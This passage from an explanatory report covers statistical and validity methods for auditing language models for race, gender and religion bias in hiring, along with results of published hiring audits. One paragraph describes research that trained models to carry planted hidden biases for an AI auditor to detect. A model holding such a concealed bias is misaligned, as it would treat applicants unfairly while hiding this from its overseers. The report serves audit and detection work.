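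| GPT-4o-mini | Asian men, Hispanic women | 0.327 | 2.7% | 2.6% | 1.06 | 0.000 |

With Gemma, nearly one comparison in ten exceeded the threshold, but the average difference was only 0.001 because large shifts in opposite directions cancelled out. An auditor who looked only at averages would have missed these shifts. These results are for the most extreme of 28 pairs per model, but the average ratios for each name group were also well above 1 in the open models (1.29 to 1.77).

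A score can change a lot when the meaning barely changes. The researchers also measured subjectivity with a program that looks up words in a list. Two of Llama's sentences about an engineer were almost identical, except that one ended "which are key responsibilities of the role". The sentence with that ending scored 1 for subjectivity, and the other scored 0.

The ratio also has a weakness as evidence about ethnicity or gender. A repeat run uses the same prompt, while a new name changes it, and any change might alter the model's wording. Nghiem and colleagues found that two names from the same ethnic group were usually less likely to produce an extreme shift than names from different groups. Differences in name length had no effect, and they concluded that the demographic contrast was responsible. However, the man and woman in each ethnic group shared a surname, such as Yang or Schwartz,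 so less of the text differed between their prompts as well.

A placebo comparison would help separate a group difference from random variation. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, included one in an audit of five newer models. They divided names from a single group into invented groups and checked how much difference they measured between them. A résumé audit could do the same with two Muslim names or two Christian names.

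### Scores in a simulated hiring round

To find out whether the wording affected decisions, Nghiem and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini and Gemma act as hiring managers and rate each applicant's fit for the job from 1 to 10. No human recruiters took part. The judge models saw the résumé, the evaluative sentence alone or the full summary, with 5,000 matched sets in each condition. These are the results for summaries written by Gemma:

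| Judge and material | Average range across eight names | Sets with a range of 2 or more | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, résumé | 0.53 | 5.4% | 5.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini, evaluative sentence | 0.74 | 14.0% | 8.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini, full summary | 0.47 | 5.9% | 4.4% |
| Gemma, résumé | 0.35 | 8.1% | 2.9% |
| Gemma, evaluative sentence | 0.71 | 20.6% | 10.2% |
| Gemma, full summary | 0.42 | 8.3% | 4.4% |

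The flip rate is the chance that two randomly chosen versions of a candidate's eight fall on opposite sides of a pass mark, here a score of 6. If *k* versions pass and 8 − *k* fail, then *k*(8 − *k*) of the 28 possible pairs have different outcomes.

- If one version passes (*k* = 1), the flip rate is 1 × 7 ÷ 28 = 25 per cent.
- If five pass (*k* = 5), it is 5 × 3 ÷ 28 = 54 per cent.

A candidate's flip rate is zero if all eight versions pass or all eight fail. An average flip rate of 8.8 per cent could mean that 35 per cent of candidates had one version whose result differed from the other seven, or that 16 per cent had a five-to-three split. Auditors should therefore report how often each value of *k* occurs.

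Large disagreements were about two and a half times as common when the judge saw only the evaluative sentence as when it saw the résumé. Scores based on the full summary were about as stable as those based on the résumé, presumably because the three factual sentences anchored them. They were less stable than the résumé scores in the tenth of sets where Gemma's agency scores varied most. With GPT-4o-mini as judge, 15.2 per cent of those sets had a range of at least 2 for the full summary, compared with 7.2 per cent for the résumé. When GPT-4o-mini had written the summaries, the figures were only 7.8 and 5.7 per cent.

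The researchers report no repeat baseline for the judges' scores. Some of the variation would probably occur even if the judges scored two summaries written under the same name. The flip rates therefore measure the instability of the whole process, and the share due to names is unknown.

### Directional and symmetric results

When GPT-4o-mini scored the résumés directly, Black and Hispanic women averaged 5.66 for fit and White men averaged 5.50, a small directional bias. With the evaluative sentence, the gap between the highest and lowest groups fell from 0.17 to 0.04, but individual candidates' scores varied more. In the most unstable sets, no name group scored highest or lowest significantly more often than the others. Nghiem and colleagues conclude that summarising turned directional bias into symmetric instability.

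Part of this result has a simpler explanation. The résumés included the applicant's name, but the summaries did not. Removing the name may have eliminated the judges' own bias, while the rewording added variation. Having the judges score résumés without names would show how much the summaries contributed.

The evidence for symmetry is also weaker for Gemma's summaries than for GPT-4o-mini's. The researchers tested for group differences in three ratings (competence, agency and fit) from each of two judges. None of the six tests was significant for GPT-4o-mini's evaluative sentences, while five were significant for Gemma's, although the differences were tiny.

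These tests may also have missed small differences because they did not account for the matching. The researchers used the Kruskal–Wallis test, which ranks all the scores together and compares the groups' ranks. With eight unrelated groups and no real difference, its statistic would average about 7. For the full summaries, all 12 statistics were below 2, which suggests that the test was too conservative for matched data. A test that shuffled names within each set, as the researchers did for length, would have been more sensitive.

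### Noise or arbitrary treatment

The main evidence that the instability is noise is that extreme shifts between names and between repeat runs tend to occur in the same sets. Of the sets with an extreme shift between names, 72 to 88 per cent also had one between repeat runs. If the two were unrelated, the overlap would be only 18 to 21 per cent.

The method itself produces some of this overlap. If a single run under one name produces an odd sentence, that sentence will differ both from the one in the repeat run and from those under the other seven names. But this also supports the sceptics, since random variation would produce single odd runs too.

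The other 12 to 28 per cent of cases may also be due to chance, because each set offers 28 chances of a large difference between names but only 8 between repeat runs. GPT-4o-mini had the largest share of agency cases without a matching repeat shift (28 per cent) even though its ratios were close to 1, which suggests that chance can produce many such cases.

However, a flip rate close to the repeat baseline does not prove that names have no effect. Bellibatlu and colleagues show why with a formula for yes-or-no decisions:

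expected flip rate between names = average repeat flip rate + (difference in pass probability)²

Suppose a candidate passes 50 per cent of the time under one name and 60 per cent under another. The repeat flip rates are 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.50 and 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.48, which average 0.49. The flip rate between the names is 0.49 + 0.10² = 0.50, so a ten-point disadvantage raises the flip rate by only one point. To detect directional bias, an auditor should count the candidates who pass only under the first name and those who pass only under the second, then test whether the counts differ.

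Nghiem and colleagues reply that arbitrary treatment is still a harm, and that ordinary fairness measures can miss it. *Arbitrariness Lies Beyond the Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (2023) examined predictions about students by models that differed only in their random starting points. After a correction intended to improve fairness, the predictions for 20 per cent of the students were little better than a coin flip.

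Nghiem and colleagues rely on a philosophical argument that is narrower than their reply suggests. Under this argument, one employer's arbitrary decision does not in itself wrong an applicant, but a system used by many employers can wrong someone by shutting them out everywhere. An effect that recurs whenever the model is given a particular name could do this, but variation that changes with every run doesn't, because the next employer's run may favour the same applicant. Two runs per name are too few to distinguish such an effect from random variation for an individual candidate, so an audit for arbitrary exclusion needs more runs.

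Unstable cases are worth finding whichever side is right. Nghiem and colleagues suggest running the model twice on each file and having a person review any case where the result changes. They estimate that this would catch about three quarters of the risky cases, but their estimate used repeat runs under all eight names. An employer has only the applicant's real name, so two runs would probably catch fewer.

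### Correcting for many comparisons

Comparing 28 pairs of name groups on two measures in four models takes 224 comparisons. At the usual 5 per cent level, about 11 would be significant by chance if names had no effect.

*Small Changes, Large Consequences* (2025), an earlier audit of résumé summaries, reports the percentage of tests that found a significant difference. For race, the highest figure was 16.76 per cent, for the model Mixtral 8x7B. If those tests were not corrected for multiple comparisons, this figure should be compared with the 5 per cent expected by chance, not with zero.

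Two corrections are common. Holm's method limits the chance of even one false positive to 5 per cent. The Benjamini–Hochberg method allows more findings and keeps the expected share of false ones among them to 5 per cent. Both begin by sorting the *p*-values from smallest to largest. In this invented example, an auditor has compared Muslim and Christian versions on five qualities:

| Quality | *p*-value | Holm limit | Benjamini–Hochberg limit |
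|---|---|---|---|
| Leadership | 0.004 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| Reliability | 0.012 | 0.0125 | 0.020 |
| Warmth | 0.020 | 0.0167 | 0.030 |
| Initiative | 0.045 | 0.025 | 0.040 |
| Expertise | 0.300 | 0.050 | 0.050 |

Without correction, four results are significant. Holm's method goes down the list and stops at the first *p*-value above its limit, so only leadership and reliability remain significant. Benjamini–Hochberg finds the last *p*-value within its limit and treats every result down to that row as significant, which adds warmth. Holm suits a few planned comparisons that might lead to an accusation of discrimination, while Benjamini–Hochberg suits a search through hundreds of words or concepts when the auditor will check the findings on new files.

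The correction for multiple comparisons must cover every comparison the auditor ran, including the ones left out of the report. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, corrects across all the pairs of models it compares.

The main study in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Young and Matthews, 2026) made 1,386 comparisons between patients of different races and sexes, so about 69 would have been significant at the 5% level by chance. None was significant after a Benjamini–Hochberg correction across all the comparisons.

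### Repeated use of the same résumé

Many summaries can come from a few candidates. In the résumé-summary study, one career history could appear in 15 matched sets for each model and run, one for each combination of five task selections and three advertisements. If a name affects a model's summaries in an unusual way in one of these sets, it may well do so in the others.

If the name effects in sets from the same career have a correlation of 0.2, the variance of the average is 1 + 14 × 0.2 = 3.8 times what it would be for independent sets. In that case, 15,000 sets contain about as much information as 4,000 independent ones. For the hiring scores, Nghiem and colleagues treated every matched set as independent, so some of their *p*-values are probably too small. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites an estimate that standard errors in typical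 evaluations of language models are 40 to 60 per cent too small.

The simplest remedy is to average all the differences from one résumé into a single number and test those numbers. Young and Matthews did this with their medical cases, using a sign-flip test, which randomly reverses the sign of each case's average difference and counts how often the overall difference is at least as large as the real one. Their set of six cases allows only 64 patterns of signs, so the smallest two-sided *p*-value is 2 ÷ 64, or 0.031. That is too large to remain significant after a correction for seven comparisons, however many times the models answered. They therefore based their conclusions mainly on a second set of 50 cases.

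Reusing résumés also creates problems if some groups get the better ones. Vohra and Ravikiran reworded their prompts for part of their sample, in which the Black names happened to be on weaker applications. Those applications had an average rating of 2.96 under the original wording, against 3.39 for the others. With the reworded prompts, applicants with Black names seemed to score 0.32 points lower, but when the researchers compared the same applications under both wordings, the effect of the rewording was −0.01.

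### Estimating the sample size

Young and Matthews use another form of the rule from the worked religion test, 7.84 ÷ *d*². It gives the smallest difference a study has an 80 per cent chance of detecting:

2.80 × *s* ÷ √*n*

where *n* is the number of résumés and *s* is the standard deviation of the difference between two versions.

Repeat runs reduce *s*, but only up to a point. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) separates the variation between a model's answers to the same question from the variation between questions, and averaging several answers reduces only the first. In an audit, the name may matter more for some résumés than for others, and repeat runs won't reduce that variation.

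Suppose an auditor wants to detect a 0.05 gap in agency between Muslim and Christian versions. A pilot study gives a variance of 0.010 for real differences between résumés and 0.040 for run-to-run noise. The required number of résumés is 7.84 × total variance ÷ 0.05².

| Summaries per version | Total variance | Résumés needed | Summaries in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.010 + 0.040 = 0.050 | 157 | 314 |
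| 5 | 0.010 + 0.008 = 0.018 | 57 | 570 |
| 20 | 0.010 + 0.002 = 0.012 | 38 | 1,520 |

If résumés are easy to obtain, using more of them is more efficient than repeating each one many times, but the audit still needs at least two summaries per version to measure the repeat baseline. Correcting for ten comparisons raises the multiplier from 7.84 to about 13.3 under Holm's strictest limit, which increases the number of résumés needed in the first row to 267.

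Pass-or-reject decisions need far larger samples because only the candidates whose outcome changes with the name show which name is favoured. Suppose 9 per cent of candidates get different outcomes under the two names, and 60 per cent of those changes favour the Christian name. Detecting that imbalance takes about 194 changed outcomes, or roughly 2,200 résumés. Auditors should use a formula meant for paired decisions. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) found that a common shortcut for adapting unpaired formulas gives an answer wrong by about a factor of two when the two rates are close.

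If the audit finds no significant gap, it should report how large a gap it could have missed. Young and Matthews could rule out a one-point difference in pain ratings on a ten-point scale, but in their first study they could not rule out differences of about 20 percentage points in how often the models recommended strong opioids. An auditor can also test the method by adding a known gap to the scores. When Vohra and Ravikiran added a gap of 0.50 to their rankings, their analysis estimated it at 0.48. When they added a gap of 0.10, the estimate was 0.08, with a confidence interval from −0.07 to 0.22, so a real gap of that size could have gone unnoticed.

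## Testing whether a bias score is valid for full passages

A gap between two groups' scores can be too large to be due to chance without being evidence of unequal treatment. If a leadership score mainly reflects sentence length, for example, the gap shows only that one group got longer sentences. Such a score isn't valid, but it may still be reliable, meaning that it stays much the same when another person assigns it or an irrelevant detail changes. A program that scores a sentence incorrectly will usually make the same error every time.

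### Eight criteria for trusting a score

Bommasani and Liang tested their DivDist measures against eight criteria from measurement theory in the social sciences. The first six in the table concern validity, and the last two concern reliability. The hiring examples are invented. In them, an auditor is scoring how much leadership a summary credits to an applicant.

| Criterion | Hiring example | Result for DivDist |
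|---|---|---|
| Face validity | "Ran three branches" scores higher than "attended meetings" | Gender scores for eight occupations matched US stereotypes, except for librarians in Wikipedia |
| Content validity | A score for unequal credit subtracts one group's result from the other's | The formula follows the definition of bias step by step |
| Convergent validity | The score agrees with recruiters who read the same summaries | Automatic and human scores correlated at 0.898 |
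| Predictive validity | Applicants with higher-scoring summaries get more interviews | Embedding scores correlated with employment data at 0.37 to 0.84 |
| Hypothesis validity | The score helps to establish whether a new prompt made summaries fairer | By this measure, seven of eight attempts to remove bias from embeddings failed |
| Consequential validity | Using the score improves hiring, and vendors do not merely avoid the listed words | Too early to judge, though HELM, a large set of model tests, had adopted the measures |
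| Agreement between raters | Two recruiters give the same summary similar marks | Kappa of 0.79 |
| Sensitivity | Removing "spearheaded" from the word list leaves the result intact | Scores from shortened lists correlated with the originals at 0.85 or more |

People read spans of Wikipedia that mentioned an occupation and marked which gender the span linked it with, while a program counted gendered words. The human and program rankings of the occupations correlated at 0.731 for one-sentence spans, 0.814 for two sentences and 0.898 for three, which is the most relevant result for passages. Longer spans did not improve the correlation further.

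However, the test covered only eight occupations, and two of them were "businessman" and "businesswoman". With so few, a correlation of 0.898 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.5 to 0.98. A rank correlation also ignores the size of the scores. The program put the occupations in nearly the right order, but it scored nurses as about 60 per cent female when human readers scored them as 87 per cent female. An auditor who needs to know how large a gap is would have to check that separately.

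Five language researchers labelled 40 passages for gender, with an agreement of 0.79. Recruiters would probably agree less often on whether a summary undersells someone, because that takes more judgement than spotting whether a passage links soldiers with men.

The employment results are for word embeddings, not text. Bommasani and Liang first compared average scores for 104 occupations with US labour data for each decade of the twentieth century, and found correlations of 0.83 for gender and 0.842 for race. But this covers only about ten decades, and women's share of many occupations rose over the century, so any score that changed steadily would correlate with it. When they instead compared the occupations with one another using data from 2010, the correlations fell to 0.42 for gender and 0.369 for race. This second test is closer to an audit, which looks for differences at one time. An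 older measure based on WEAT had a higher correlation for gender on this test, at 0.505.

Religion appears only in the tests of methods for removing bias. One method lowered the religion score it was designed to lower, from 0.253 to 0.217, while the DivDist score for the same embeddings rose from 0.023 to 0.074. Bommasani and Liang have a good reason to prefer DivDist, their own measure, because the other score adds the groups' associations when it should subtract them. But that is an argument from content validity, and no human readers checked either score for religion.

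The text measure remains untested for religion, and the only generated text in the study came from GPT-2, a 2019 model. Gender is also unusually easy to count, because English pronouns mark it in most sentences about a person. Matched sets make counting group words unnecessary, so a test needs to check whether the score for leadership, or any other quality, agrees with readers' judgments of that quality in the summary.

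### Brief tests and longer writing

A brief test takes less work than analysing thousands of passages, so it would be useful if it could predict the bias in those passages. Lum and colleagues examined whether one could do so for gender and occupation. Their brief test gave a model the start of a sentence, such as "accountant is", and added up the probabilities that the next word would be male ("he", "his") or female ("she", "her"). It covered 40 occupations, half of them mostly male and half mostly female.

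They calculated three measures from the results. The invented figures below show how the measures differ.

| Occupation | Male | Female | Male minus female | Stereotyped minus counter-stereotyped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse (mostly women) | 0.20 | 0.80 | −0.60 | 0.60 |
| Teacher (mostly women) | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.20 | −0.20 |
| Carpenter (mostly men) | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

- **Neutrality** is the average gap between male and female, ignoring its direction: (0.60 + 0.20 + 0.80) ÷ 3 = 0.53.
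- **Skew** keeps the direction, so opposite gaps cancel: (−0.60 + 0.20 + 0.80) ÷ 3 = 0.13.
- **Stereotype** is the average of the last column: (0.60 − 0.20 + 0.80) ÷ 3 = 0.40.

The models then wrote longer texts about people in the same occupations. The three tasks were to write a bedtime story about a child who grows up to do the job, a profile of an imaginary customer with that job, and a short paragraph for someone learning English. Each model wrote at least 30 texts per occupation and task. The researchers classed a text as male if more than half of its gendered pronouns were male, and applied the same three formulas.

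They tested three sizes of Llama 2, four sizes of Google's Flan-PaLM, GPT-4 and Mixtral. GPT-4 and Mixtral did not reveal the probabilities that the brief test requires, so only seven models could take part in the comparison between brief and long. These are the rank correlations:

| Long task | Neutrality | Skew | Stereotype |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bedtime stories | −0.07 | 0.57 | 0.36 |
| Customer profiles | −0.25 | 0.54 | −0.36 |
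| Language exercises | 0.18 | −0.39 | 0.54 |

The correlations average 0.12, and none is significant. Scores on the long tasks were also only weakly correlated with one another. Across all nine models, the average correlation was 0.04 between stories and profiles, 0.06 between stories and exercises, and 0.18 between profiles and exercises.

This is good evidence against relying on the brief test to choose a model, but weak evidence that its scores are unrelated to bias in full passages. With seven models, only a correlation of about 0.79 or more would be significant, so the study could easily have missed a moderate relationship. The finding that the brief test was no better than chance at picking the least biased model is similarly limited, because the test failed in all nine attempts but random picks would have succeeded only about once.

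In an appendix to the study, the researchers compared occupations instead of models, using the three Llama 2 models and averaging the results over ten wordings of each prompt. The brief test's stereotype scores correlated at 0.67 to 0.89 with those in the customer profiles and at 0.68 to 0.82 with those in the language exercises, but the correlations with bedtime stories were negative (−0.20 to −0.65). A brief test may therefore help to find the occupations that a model stereotypes, even if it can't rank models, but it would have been misleading for bedtime stories.

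All these texts describe invented people, and the measures record only whether those people are men or women. A hiring tool writes about a real applicant, so the bias would be in how it describes that person.

In *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025) studied text closer to the kind used in screening. They gave models a questionnaire that psychologists use to measure sexism, with items such as "Women seek to gain power by getting control over men." They also had the models write reference letters for male and female candidates, and counted the stereotypically gendered words. Across 16 models, those with higher sexism scores tended to write less gendered letters. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, scored low for sexism, but its letters praised women for qualities such as a "warm and generous spirit".

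The questionnaire had passed another validity check, in which models with higher sexism scores also scored higher on a racism questionnaire (a correlation of 0.47), as people do. Agreement between two similar tests therefore does not guarantee that either predicts what a model writes. Jung and colleagues suggest that blunt questions about women may trigger safety training that a request for a letter does not. The letters are an imperfect standard, though, because the prompts gave few details about the candidates and bias was measured with a word count.

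### Story continuations and multiple-choice answers

The Bias Benchmark for Question Answering (BBQ) is a common multiple-choice test. In one item, a man and a woman both leave graduate school, and the question is which of them decided to pursue a different career. The answer isn't in the passage, so the right choice is "unknown".

In *Social Bias Benchmark for Generation*, Jin, Kang and colleagues (2025) turned these items into stories to create a benchmark called BBG. The story version of this item adds that "one" plans to marry and adopt children while "the other" has a new job opportunity. The model continues the story, and GPT-4 determines from the continuation which character is which. If the woman leaves to start a family, the continuation fits the stereotype.

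Every story runs twice, with the two people introduced in the opposite order the second time. A model that always treats the first person as "one" counts as neutral, because its answer depends on the order, not the stereotype. A model that never reveals who is who also counts as neutral. The bias score is the share of biased results minus the share that go against the stereotype. If 60 of 100 pairs of stories are neutral, 28 are biased and 12 go against the stereotype, the score is 0.28 − 0.12 = 0.16.

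The study covered ten models in English and Korean. These are the bias scores for five of them:

| Model | English, multiple choice | English, stories | Korean, multiple choice | Korean, stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.238 | 0.124 | 0.287 | 0.126 |
| GPT-4o | 0.019 | 0.161 | 0.109 | 0.250 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.291 | 0.157 | 0.398 | 0.167 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.027 | 0.103 | 0.113 | 0.242 |
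| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.091 | 0.180 | 0.275 | 0.184 |

On the multiple-choice test, GPT-4o was far less biased than GPT-3.5, but its stories were more biased in both English and Korean. Across all ten models, the multiple-choice and story bias scores had no detectable relationship in English and a slightly negative one in Korean (*p* = 0.048). Jin and colleagues report that within a family of models, the more capable ones tended to do better on the questions and worse on the stories, although Claude was an exception in English.

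The difference in format probably explains part of this, because a capable model can learn to answer "unknown", but a story is awkward to continue without deciding who did what. Only 55 to 69 per cent of the English results were neutral.

In the English stories, religion had the second-highest average bias, after age. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the lowest overall score but was more biased than other models on religion. An employer concerned about religious bias could therefore pick the wrong model by comparing overall scores.

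GPT-4 may have misread some of the stories. It answered 97 per cent of the original BBQ questions correctly, but the stories are longer, and Jin and colleagues acknowledge that it may make more mistakes on them. *Dual-Metric Evaluation of Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the finding some independent support. It tested models on Nepali stereotypes and found that a model's agreement with a stereotype was a poor predictor of whether the text it wrote followed that stereotype.

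### Embedding scores and bias in applications

Researchers met a similar problem before chat models existed. By 2020, many were using WEAT to judge whether they had removed bias from embeddings, assuming that systems built on those embeddings would become fairer too. Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020), in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, tested that assumption by experiment:

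1. They trained embeddings with word2vec and a similar method, fastText, and measured their bias with WEAT.
2. They built systems on these embeddings for two tasks, working out whom a pronoun refers to (in English) and detecting hate speech (in English and Spanish).
3. They measured each system's bias as the difference in its accuracy between groups, for example between hate speech aimed at women and at men.
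4. They made the embeddings more or less biased, either by removing some sentences from the training text or by moving words closer together or further apart afterwards. Then they measured everything again.

Raising or lowering the WEAT score had no consistent effect on the bias of the finished system. The clearest positive correlation, in the pronoun task with word2vec, was only moderate, and it disappeared with fastText. The Spanish tests showed no positive correlation overall, and some correlations were negative.

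Because the researchers changed the embeddings' bias deliberately, their results are stronger evidence than a comparison of existing models. But the systems only classified text, and they used fixed embeddings, which current language models have replaced. The pronoun task was the exception. Like the WEAT lists, it used words for common careers, so a score may predict bias better when the test and the application have similar content.

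Bommasani and Liang found a comparable gap in GPT-2. Its internal embeddings were more gender-biased than its training data, but much of that extra bias did not appear in the text it generated.

### Two explanations for the disagreement

One explanation is that brief tests are invalid because they measure something other than the bias that affects long text. Another is that bias depends on the task, so a model has no single level of bias that a test could measure.

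*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) compared how 56 benchmarks ranked 53 models. The ranking by accuracy on BBQ, a social bias benchmark, was closer to those from reasoning tests than to those from other bias tests. A model can get a BBQ question wrong because it stereotypes people or because it fails to notice that the passage lacks the answer. Companies often report BBQ accuracy as their only bias result, so they may be presenting better reasoning as greater fairness.

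The long tasks support the second explanation, because the stories, profiles and exercises ranked the models differently. If each model had one level of bias that the brief tests measured badly, the rankings should have been similar. Desai and colleagues found a related pattern, with gender and race scores from the same benchmark more alike than gender scores from different benchmarks. This could mean that bias varies with the task, or that the scores mostly reflect the format of the test. Desai and colleagues do not treat weak correlations as proof of badly made tests, because a concept like bias may have several dimensions.

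Random error could also hide a real relationship. The correlation between two tests can't normally exceed √(*r*₁ × *r*₂), where *r*₁ and *r*₂ are their reliabilities, meaning how well each test correlates with a repeat of itself. Two tests with reliabilities of 0.5 could not correlate above 0.5 even if they measured the same thing. If both reliabilities were 0.9, a correlation of 0.1 would show that the tests measure different things. Lum and colleagues found that rewording the prompts changed the results of the long tasks less than those of the brief test, at least for Llama 2. Error is therefore a less convincing explanation for the disagreement among the long tasks, although nine models are too few to rule it out.

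Both explanations are probably partly right. Multiple-choice tests have identifiable faults, but fixing them would not make bias in a story predict bias in a customer profile. Either way, an employer should test the kind of text the tool writes. A score validated on résumé summaries needs to be validated again before anyone applies it to reference letters.

Whether brief tests are merely faulty or bias itself depends on the task matters more to researchers, because a better general test is possible only in the first case. The strong correlations between occupations in the Llama 2 models are the best reason to keep looking for brief tests that work for particular tasks.

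### Planting a known bias

When an audit finds no bias, the model may have treated the groups alike, or the measure may have missed a difference. A positive control helps tell these apart. The investigator plants a known difference and checks whether the measure detects it.

*Minimal But Conditional* (2026), a July audit of how three models evaluate résumés, notes that studies rarely confirm that their method can detect bias. Its positive control showed that the models' marks reflected real differences in candidates' quality, so the models did not appear fair merely because they gave every résumé the same mark. The researchers then tried to provoke bias by weakening the candidates, loosening the prompt and adding language about "culture fit", but bias by race and gender stayed very small throughout.

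This null result is more convincing than one from a single test because the audit also tried to provoke bias. But the control planted a difference in quality rather than a difference between groups, so it doesn't establish how small a racial or gender bias the audit could have found. The harder conditions don't establish this either, because nobody knew beforehand how much bias they should produce.

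An investigator can plant a group difference at three points:

- **In the scores.** Adding a fixed amount to one group's scores, as Vohra and Ravikiran did, tests the statistical analysis but not the scoring.
- **In the passages.** Editing one group's summaries tests the scoring as well.
- **In the model.** Training or instructing a model to favour a group tests the whole audit, including whether the prompts bring the bias out.

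In *How to train your model organism* (2026), researchers used medical questions to train models to have particular biases, then had an AI auditor look for them. The auditor started with ten answers: three that showed the bias, two to the same kind of question with the patient's group swapped, and five ordinary ones. The researchers matched the answers for accuracy, because otherwise the auditor could have found the bias just by studying the wrong answers. Likewise, in a hiring test, the planted summaries should not be noticeably shorter or clumsier than the rest.

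Editing passages is easier for most auditors. Suppose a model writes 200 pairs of summaries, with the same name in both halves of each pair. The auditor randomly labels one summary in each pair A and the other B, so there is no real group difference. An editor then weakens 50 of the B summaries, and human raters judge that each edit lowers the leadership credited to the applicant by 0.20. The true average gap is 50 × 0.20 ÷ 200 = 0.05. These invented results are for a word count on the same scale:

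| Planted change | True gap | Measured gap | Share found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker verb ("helped with" for "led") | 0.05 | 0.045 | 90% |
| Hedge added ("appears to have led") | 0.05 | 0.010 | 20% |
| Achievement left out | 0.05 | 0.005 | 10% |
| None | 0 | 0.001 | |

If this word count later shows no gap between Muslim and Christian applicants, the auditor can be fairly confident that there is no bias in the choice of verbs, but not in what was omitted. The last row is a negative control, which checks that the score doesn't show a gap where none exists. The editor should not see the word list, because replacing only listed words would guarantee a good result. Real bias may also be subtler than anything an editor plants, so testing with planted bias may overestimate what the measure can find.

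### A validation procedure for an auditor

1. **Define the score.** Write down the quality it should measure and what else could move it, such as length, writing style or wording copied from the résumé.
2. **Get human ratings.** Have people who know the job rate about 100 matched pairs of summaries from the actual tool, with the names hidden, and report their agreement. Another program is a poor substitute. In *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026), language models' sentiment scores correlated with one another at 0.85, but their average correlated with a dictionary measure at only 0.29. *Validating LLMs in social science* (2026) warns that agreement with unvalidated computer-made labels is little evidence of validity.
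3. **Compare differences within pairs.** A score can agree with raters across all summaries merely because directors sound more like leaders than clerks do. The auditor should check whether it agrees on which of two summaries of the same person is stronger, and by how much.
4. **Try to break the score.** Change the length or style of a summary without changing its meaning, and repeat the scoring with part of the word list or a different judge model. Large changes in the result mean that the score depends on something irrelevant.
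5. **Plant known differences.** Include omissions and hedges as well as weaker words, and some pairs with no planted difference. Report the share of each kind that the score finds.
6. **Test the effect on decisions.** Have recruiters choose applicants from the summaries, and check whether those with higher scores are more likely to be shortlisted.
7. **Limit the conclusion.** State which groups, languages, models and kinds of document the validation covered, and repeat it when any of them changes. Report a null result from too small a sample as underpowered, as *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) recommends.

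## What audits of hiring and screening models have found

Published audits of hiring models have reached different conclusions about how large the bias is and which groups benefit. Early studies found familiar patterns, such as a preference for White applicants. Many later studies found small gaps, or an advantage for women and Black applicants. Much of this variation arises because the researchers gave the models different tasks.

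### Early tests with names

Koh, Plata and Chai (2023), in *BAD*, had ChatGPT write 240 sample résumés, given only a name for each. The names signalled men and women from four groups (White, Black, Hispanic, and Asian or Pacific Islander), with 30 résumés for each combination. ChatGPT made 67 per cent of the people with Asian or Pacific Islander names software engineers, compared with 27 per cent of everyone else. It gave that job to 54 per cent of the men, 20 per cent of the women and none of the White women. It gave marketing jobs to 72 per cent of the people with White names.

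The link between ethnicity and type of job was highly significant, but the test exaggerates the strength of the evidence because it treated all 240 résumés as independent. The researchers generated five résumés per name, so each group of 30 came from about six names. The experiment also gave ChatGPT no real record to assess, so it measures what the model assumed about people from their names, not how the model would judge an applicant.

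In *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval* (2024), Wilson and Caliskan studied retrieval, a task closer to screening, in which an embedding model ranks résumés by their cosine similarity to a job description. They put names at the top of 554 public résumés, compared these with 571 job descriptions, and selected the closest 10 per cent for each description. They ran 27 tests, one for each combination of three models and nine occupations. White names were significantly over-represented in 85.1 per cent of the tests and Black names in 8.6 per cent. Men's names were over-represented in 51.9 per cent and women's in 11.1 per cent. When only White men's and Black men's names were compared, the White men's names did better in every test.

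The 85 per cent is a share of tests, so it doesn't show how far ahead the White names were. It also depends on which names the researchers used. To mirror the US population, they first chose White names that were about 5.5 times as common in a large collection of text as the Black men's names. When they switched to White names that were as rare as the Black ones, Black names were ahead in 51.9 per cent of tests and White names in 22.2 per cent. The second comparison comes closer to isolating race. But if real Black applicants tend to have rarer names, a model that penalises rare names still puts them at a disadvantage.

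### Later audits with the opposite result

*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, the study from the Chinese University of Hong Kong, used chat models instead. Gao, Jiang and Yan showed 14 models one candidate at a time and asked whether to offer a phone interview, yes or no. Each model judged 24,024 pairs of candidates who differed only in having a distinctively Black or White name. A second test compared men with women. These are the results for six of the models, with positive gaps favouring White or male candidates:

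| Model | Answered yes | White minus Black, points | Male minus female, points | Pairs with different answers for the two races |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo (2023) | 91% | +2.12 | +1.92 | 5.8% |
| Claude 3 Haiku (2024) | 25% | −0.35 (not significant) | −5.80 | 9.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini (2024) | 48% | −0.61 | −1.85 | 3.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B (2024) | 42% | −3.01 | −0.84 | 15.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 (2025) | 44% | −1.04 | −2.12 | 9.2% |
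| GPT-5.4-mini (2026) | 78% | −0.14 (not significant) | +0.11 (not significant) | 7.4% |

None of the 13 models released since 2024 significantly favoured White candidates. The researchers suggest that developers' efforts to reduce bias first overcorrected and then brought some models close to neutral. The OpenAI models in the table fit that pattern, but GPT-3.5-turbo is the only model from 2023, and one model is too few to judge a whole generation by.

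A model can also produce equal average results for two groups while giving different answers to matched candidates, if those differences favour each group about equally often. GPT-5.4-mini had no detectable racial gap, yet the two candidates got different answers in 7.4 per cent of pairs. The study did not measure how often the model's answer changes when the same prompt is repeated, so some of those differences may have nothing to do with the names.

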